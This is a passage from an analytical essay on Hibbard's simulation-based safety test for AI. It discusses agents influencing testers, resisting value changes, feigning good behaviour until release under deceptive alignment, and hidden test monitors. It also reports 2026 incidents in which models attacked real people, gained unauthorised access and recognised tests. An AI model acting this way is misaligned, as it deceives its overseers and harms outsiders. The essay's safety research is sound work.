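These examples matter because Hibbard's first safeguard assumes that designers know the agent's goal and can apply it to the simulated world. With an explicit utility function, they can replace each real observation and action with its simulated counterpart. They can't do this with a trained neural network, which has no separate line of code that specifies its goal. Everitt and Hutter note that utility functions may be very hard to specify by hand when designers can't interpret an agent's internal picture of the world. If training has given a network goals that concern real people, putting it in a simulation won't redirect those goals to simulated people. The agent would then have a reason to influence its testers, like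 the one that sought real profits.

Hibbard also needs the agent to keep the goal it starts with. An agent can generally be expected to do this, because it judges a proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now, and a later self with different aims would usually do worse by that standard. The same tendency gave the companion paper's agent a reason to resist updates to its values, and Everitt and Hutter point out that in the extreme case an agent would remove its own ability to learn. In Hibbard's test, the tendency is useful because it protects the rule that nothing after the cutoff counts.

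A proof of this kind may not fully apply to a real system. In his book, Hibbard writes that any real system has to approximate the best action, which makes it difficult to prove that an agent will keep to its designers' intentions. An agent that approximates could alter its goals by mistake. He suggests that designers estimate the probability of failure and try to reduce it, since they can't hope for certainty.

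### Testers who want the AI for themselves

Hibbard thought the greatest risk was that the testers might modify the system so that the AI acted in the real world on their behalf. The AI would not have to bribe them, he says, because intelligent people would see for themselves what a powerful AI could do for them.

The safeguards against bribery offer no protection here, because they remove the agent's motives but don't change the testers'. One of them also depends on the testers keeping the rule against looking early. A tester who broke that rule would restore the two-way contact it is meant to prevent.

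A dishonest tester might need to change only the weight given to each person's ratings, leaving the system for learning what people value as it was. The companion paper's design weights everyone's ratings equally. Hibbard's book considers what happens if the owners of an AI use unequal weights, which they could base on how many shares each person holds in the company. At the extreme, one person has all the weight and the AI serves that person alone.

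The owners of the learned model might be tempted to misuse it even if they had no AI to test. Hibbard's book opens with an imaginary company called Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion and combines what it learns into a model of society. The company can predict which ideas and products will spread, and how to promote policies that favour it. A decision support system would contain the same kind of model, so its owners would have to guard the model as carefully as the agents they ran in it.

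Hibbard thought a society that took the risks of AI seriously could look for a remedy in its experience of managing nuclear weapons. He quotes Elliott, who wrote in a 2005 paper on the safety of American nuclear weapons that the human factor is "perhaps the weakest link". In the book, he adds that the people who develop and test AI should make awareness of their own temptation a prominent part of their working culture, so that everyone expects it and watches for it. The comparison is limited because a stolen warhead would be missing from the inventory, while a program can be copied without removing the original.

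Hibbard's other remedy was transparency, which he considered the most robust defence against conflicts of interest. He wanted the results of AI tests to be public so that people could make informed decisions about policy. In a later chapter, he argued that those who design and manage advanced AI represent the interests of all humanity, whether or not they realise it. He wanted the law to recognise this relationship and the public to have access to their work.

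Publishing everything would make some of the earlier problems worse. If a recording contained a persuasive offer, millions of people would see it instead of a few trained testers. The recordings would also show simulated versions of real people, whom anyone could search for by name or photograph. Publishing only the statistics, the agent's design and the rules of the test would avoid most of these problems. Outsiders would then need a way to check that the statistics were accurate, perhaps by sending inspectors to examine the full recordings.

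Organisations may face the same temptation as individual testers. Hibbard expected companies and governments to use advanced AI as a tool in economic and military competition, and he regarded this as the greatest danger of AI. He hoped a decision support system would alert them to the long-term consequences of decisions made "in the heat of competition". But he also thought that those close to building a superintelligent AI might cut corners on ethics to get one, and they would be under the same pressure when they tested it.

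## Would the results tell designers what they need to know?

A simulation run only has to show what the proposed agent is aiming for, which is enough to expose many bad goals. Hibbard didn't expect the simulated future to come true. In his book, he imagines a chief executive who tells an AI to maximise profits, and the AI breaks the law whenever it can calculate a way to avoid the legal consequences. If designers saw this in a simulation, they could reject the goal even if the model was wrong about which laws the AI would break and when.

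Some harms would be hard to spot in the display. Hibbard warns that an AI could stir up hatred and con people out of their wealth without the people knowing it was the cause. Designers watching a recording of such a society might see growing poverty and anger and blame ordinary politics. To check, they could run the same world with an agent that does nothing and compare the results.

### Errors that the agent and the test share

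In the 2012 design, the agent and the simulation use the same learned model, so any mistake in it affects both. In the earlier example of an AI that can treat patients or flatter them, treatment gives a 0.9 chance of good health and flattery gives 0.3. Suppose the model wrongly gives flattery a 0.95 chance. An agent that scores outcomes by patients' health will then flatter everyone, and about 95 per cent of the simulated patients will be healthy. The designers will see no reason to object, but after they release the AI, only about 30 per cent of real patients will be healthy.

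Running more simulations would give the designers a more precise estimate of the model's figure, to within about half a percentage point with 10,000 simulated patients, but the figure would still be wrong.

An agent that chooses the action with the best predicted result tends to choose one whose result the model overestimates. Suppose it can choose among 20 treatments that each cure half of all patients, and the model's estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 percentage points too high or too low. The chance that none of the estimates is too high is about one in a million. The agent will therefore almost certainly choose a treatment whose estimate is too high, and the simulation will show a cure rate of 60 per cent. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the agent considers more actions.

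Hibbard accepts in his book that an agent can carry out its designers' intentions only as accurately as its model allows. He suggests letting an agent act in the world only once the model's estimated error is small enough. Designers could estimate this error by holding back the last year of observations and checking how well the model predicts them. This would reveal the mistake about flattery if enough patients had received flattery that year.

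Designers could also have the agent plan with one model and simulate the world with a second. If the second model had the correct figure for flattery, about 70 per cent of the simulated patients would be unwell. The book's version of the test allows this, because it accepts any rule for choosing actions, including one that uses its own model. But two models learned from the same observations might both be wrong about anything the observations don't cover.

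### What human-level surrogates leave out

The observations show how people respond to surrogate agents of roughly human intelligence, but the agent under test may be far more capable. It might think of an argument that no human-level AI could devise, and the observations would contain no example of how people react to it.

Hibbard's rule for choosing a model makes this worse, because it favours short programs. Suppose one program includes a 50-bit rule describing how people respond to superhuman persuasion. Nothing in the history triggers the rule, so the program fits the observations no better than the same program without it. Each extra bit divides a program's prior probability by four, so the longer program is about 10^30 times less probable, and the learner discards it even if it is correct. The shorter program might still predict the response correctly if the response follows from rules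 it already uses to fit the history, as a good model of the brain might predict the effects of a new drug. But the designers couldn't confirm this from their observations.

The surrogates also bring back part of what Hibbard called a "chicken-and-egg problem" for safe AI. His learner avoids it by not acting, but the surrogates have to act. Each talks to only one person, so modelling everyone would take about eight billion of them. Keeping them apart may stop them from building a model of society, but a surrogate could still give its companion bad advice or make that person dependent on it. Anyone who could build eight billion trustworthy surrogates would already have made human-level AI safe without the decision support system, so the test would be useful only for more capable AI.

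Designers could start with weaker surrogates, test a slightly stronger AI in the resulting model, and use that AI as the next surrogate if it passed. Each test would then require less extrapolation from the evidence, but it would still involve an agent more capable than any in the history.

### Whether the agent would feign good behaviour

Hibbard argues in his book that an agent would not behave well in the simulation just to get released. Its goal concerns only the simulated world, so release has no value to it and it has no reason to hide what it is trying to do.

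Designers would want the released agent to care about the real world rather than the simulation, so it couldn't be exactly the agent they tested. If they wrote the goal as an explicit utility function, they could translate it so that the released agent gave each real history the score that the tested agent gave the matching simulated history. The two agents would then behave alike if the world matched the model and neither agent used the fact that one of them was in a test. The argument holds up fairly well for an agent with an explicit utility function.

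Today's AI models acquire their goals in training. Developers adjust a network's weights until its behaviour scores well, but more than one goal may lead to that behaviour. For example, an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order can learn to follow a companion that knows the order. It may then keep following a companion that leads it the wrong way.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more serious possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A trained system might have a long-term goal of its own and understand that its developers would change it if it behaved badly. It would then have a reason to behave well until it was free to pursue its goal.

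Suppose release is worth 100 to such a system, and misbehaving after release would be worth an extra 10. If it misbehaves in a test, it loses the 100. It therefore does better to behave well whenever it thinks the chance of being in a test is above 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Hibbard's safeguards don't change this. Testers decide whether to release the system only after the run has ended, and if they didn't write its goal, they can't make that goal give no value to later events.

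### Hiding the test

In *The "big red button" is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz try to keep the AI from knowing that it is being tested. They assume that testers can't inspect how it makes decisions. The AI runs inside a virtual machine (a software imitation of a computer), and a hidden "ethical core" runs beneath it. At irregular intervals, the core matches a simulated environment to what the AI's sensors are picking up. It then copies the AI and puts the copy in a simulated situation where one response is clearly right. The original keeps working and doesn't know about the copy. If the copy fails, the core shuts both down.

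One of their examples is a rescue robot that tries to report as many wounded people as possible. It might learn to wound healthy people to have more to report. If the copy did this in the simulation, the core could shut down the original before it hurt anyone.

Arnold and Scheutz compare the danger of cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers designed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. They concede that passing their own test doesn't guarantee that a system is ethical. They expect cheating to be difficult because a computer can easily generate a moral problem along with its answer, but finding the answer is hard. This isn't very reassuring, because a capable AI might notice that a scene looked staged, and might know the right answer but give it only when it suspected a test.

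Hibbard would test an AI once, before release. If it were instead tested at irregular intervals and could never rule out a test, the calculation above would give it a reason to behave well after release too. However, Arnold and Scheutz have no method for measuring slow harms, such as a way of sharing resources that seems fair at first but eventually causes shortages. Hibbard's simulations could cover decades, so they might reveal such harms if the model were accurate enough.

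### Tests of current AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has run small-scale tests that resemble parts of Hibbard's design, such as putting a proposed agent to work and looking for harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. This is weaker evidence about the models if they recognised the test.

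In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

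Hibbard worried that a simulated agent might try to influence the real world. Mythos 5 instead treated real people as part of a simulation, and had stated that its targets were simulated.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator then supplied the results of the model's next actions, for up to 50 turns. Hibbard's simulations also start from a recorded history, but he did not propose editing that history to learn what influences the agent.

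After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Even with 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. These results support Hibbard's decision to run the proposed agent, because questioning it could have misled designers.

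Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its written reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
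| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more readily than it would in the real world. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent could therefore be too high, although the attacks broke its instructions even within the simulation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can also make a model attack less if it realises that the test concerns its behaviour. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 per cent of its runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models were better behaved or had recognised the test. Both measures of awareness in these runs come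 from what models wrote in their reasoning, so they miss anything a model recognised but didn't write down.

For models like these, a simulation has to be realistic even if designers only want to learn about the models' goals. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their results on the replayed incident because it showed too much awareness of the simulation, and they are working to make their simulations more realistic.

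In their exercises, Opus 5 ran the simulations and was also one of the eight models tested. If it had mistaken ideas about how people or computers respond, those could have shaped both its actions and their simulated results. Repeating its runs with a different model as the simulator would show whether this affected its 1 per cent rate.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Both the model and its testers can be wrong about this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Developers have good reason not to release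 a model that attacks people in a simulation, but good behaviour there gives them weaker grounds for release, because the model may have recognised the test.

These exercises are also far smaller than what Hibbard had in mind. Each follows a model through one task, while he wanted to follow a whole society for years. His simulation would have to predict how particular living people would respond, and success in a short exercise with invented characters is weak evidence that this is possible.

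### Airbags before cars

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought this kind of work was premature. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* (2015), he compared designing specific safeguards against advanced AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. When MIRI put this objection to Hibbard, he replied that the first car designers could have anticipated some dangers, because they knew from carriage accidents that people travelling at speed get hurt, and they knew that concentrated fuel can catch fire. Similarly, he said, we already know that a useful AI will need a lot of information about individual people, and that nobody will be able to check everything it does. He added that a car accident can't threaten all of humanity, but some AI failures could, and they could be hard to correct once the system was running.

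In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) made a broader case for studying machines that nobody can build yet. They noted that scientists developed much of the theory of spaceflight before anyone launched a spacecraft. They accepted that the idealised agents in their mathematics might never lead to useful designs, but argued that studying these agents could still reveal safety problems early.

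Hibbard's reply is convincing about the dangers. He foresaw that an AI might recognise a simulation and try to influence its testers, long before any model could. But Littman objected to specific safeguards, and Hibbard's depend on a goal that designers can write down and redirect, which today's trained networks lack.

### The people in the model

Hibbard writes that the simulation contains no humans, only a model of them. But he argues in his book that minds have a physical basis and that technology will eventually produce artificial brains with minds like ours. If he is right, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might have experiences, including suffering. A program might instead predict what people say and do without feeling anything. The learner selects a program for its length and its fit to the observations, so designers wouldn't know whether the program had experiences.

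If the modelled people could suffer, the test might cause suffering on an enormous scale. A hundred runs, each covering 20 years and eight billion people, would contain 16 trillion years of simulated life. Some of those lives would probably be terrible, because the test is meant to find out which AI designs lead to disaster. The companion paper's method could add to the suffering, because modelled people would explore and rate possible futures, some of which might include their own deaths.

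The rule against looking at a run before it ends, which guards against bribery, would also prevent testers from stopping a run that had gone badly. They could program the system to stop if, say, average health fell below a certain level. But an agent that knew about this cutoff might keep average health just above it, and designers would then see better behaviour than they would get without the cutoff. Less detailed models of people might reduce the risk of suffering but would probably predict less accurately.

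The design would have a drawback for real people too, because the learner has to observe them closely. Hibbard writes that it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He accepted it because he thought the alternative, many competing AI systems, might be more dangerous. He told MIRI that people would want close relationships with AI and that banning them was unrealistic, but that an informed public might demand rules on how companies could use those relationships.

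People who refused to talk to a surrogate would be less protected, because a model with less information about them would be less likely to show that an AI would harm them.
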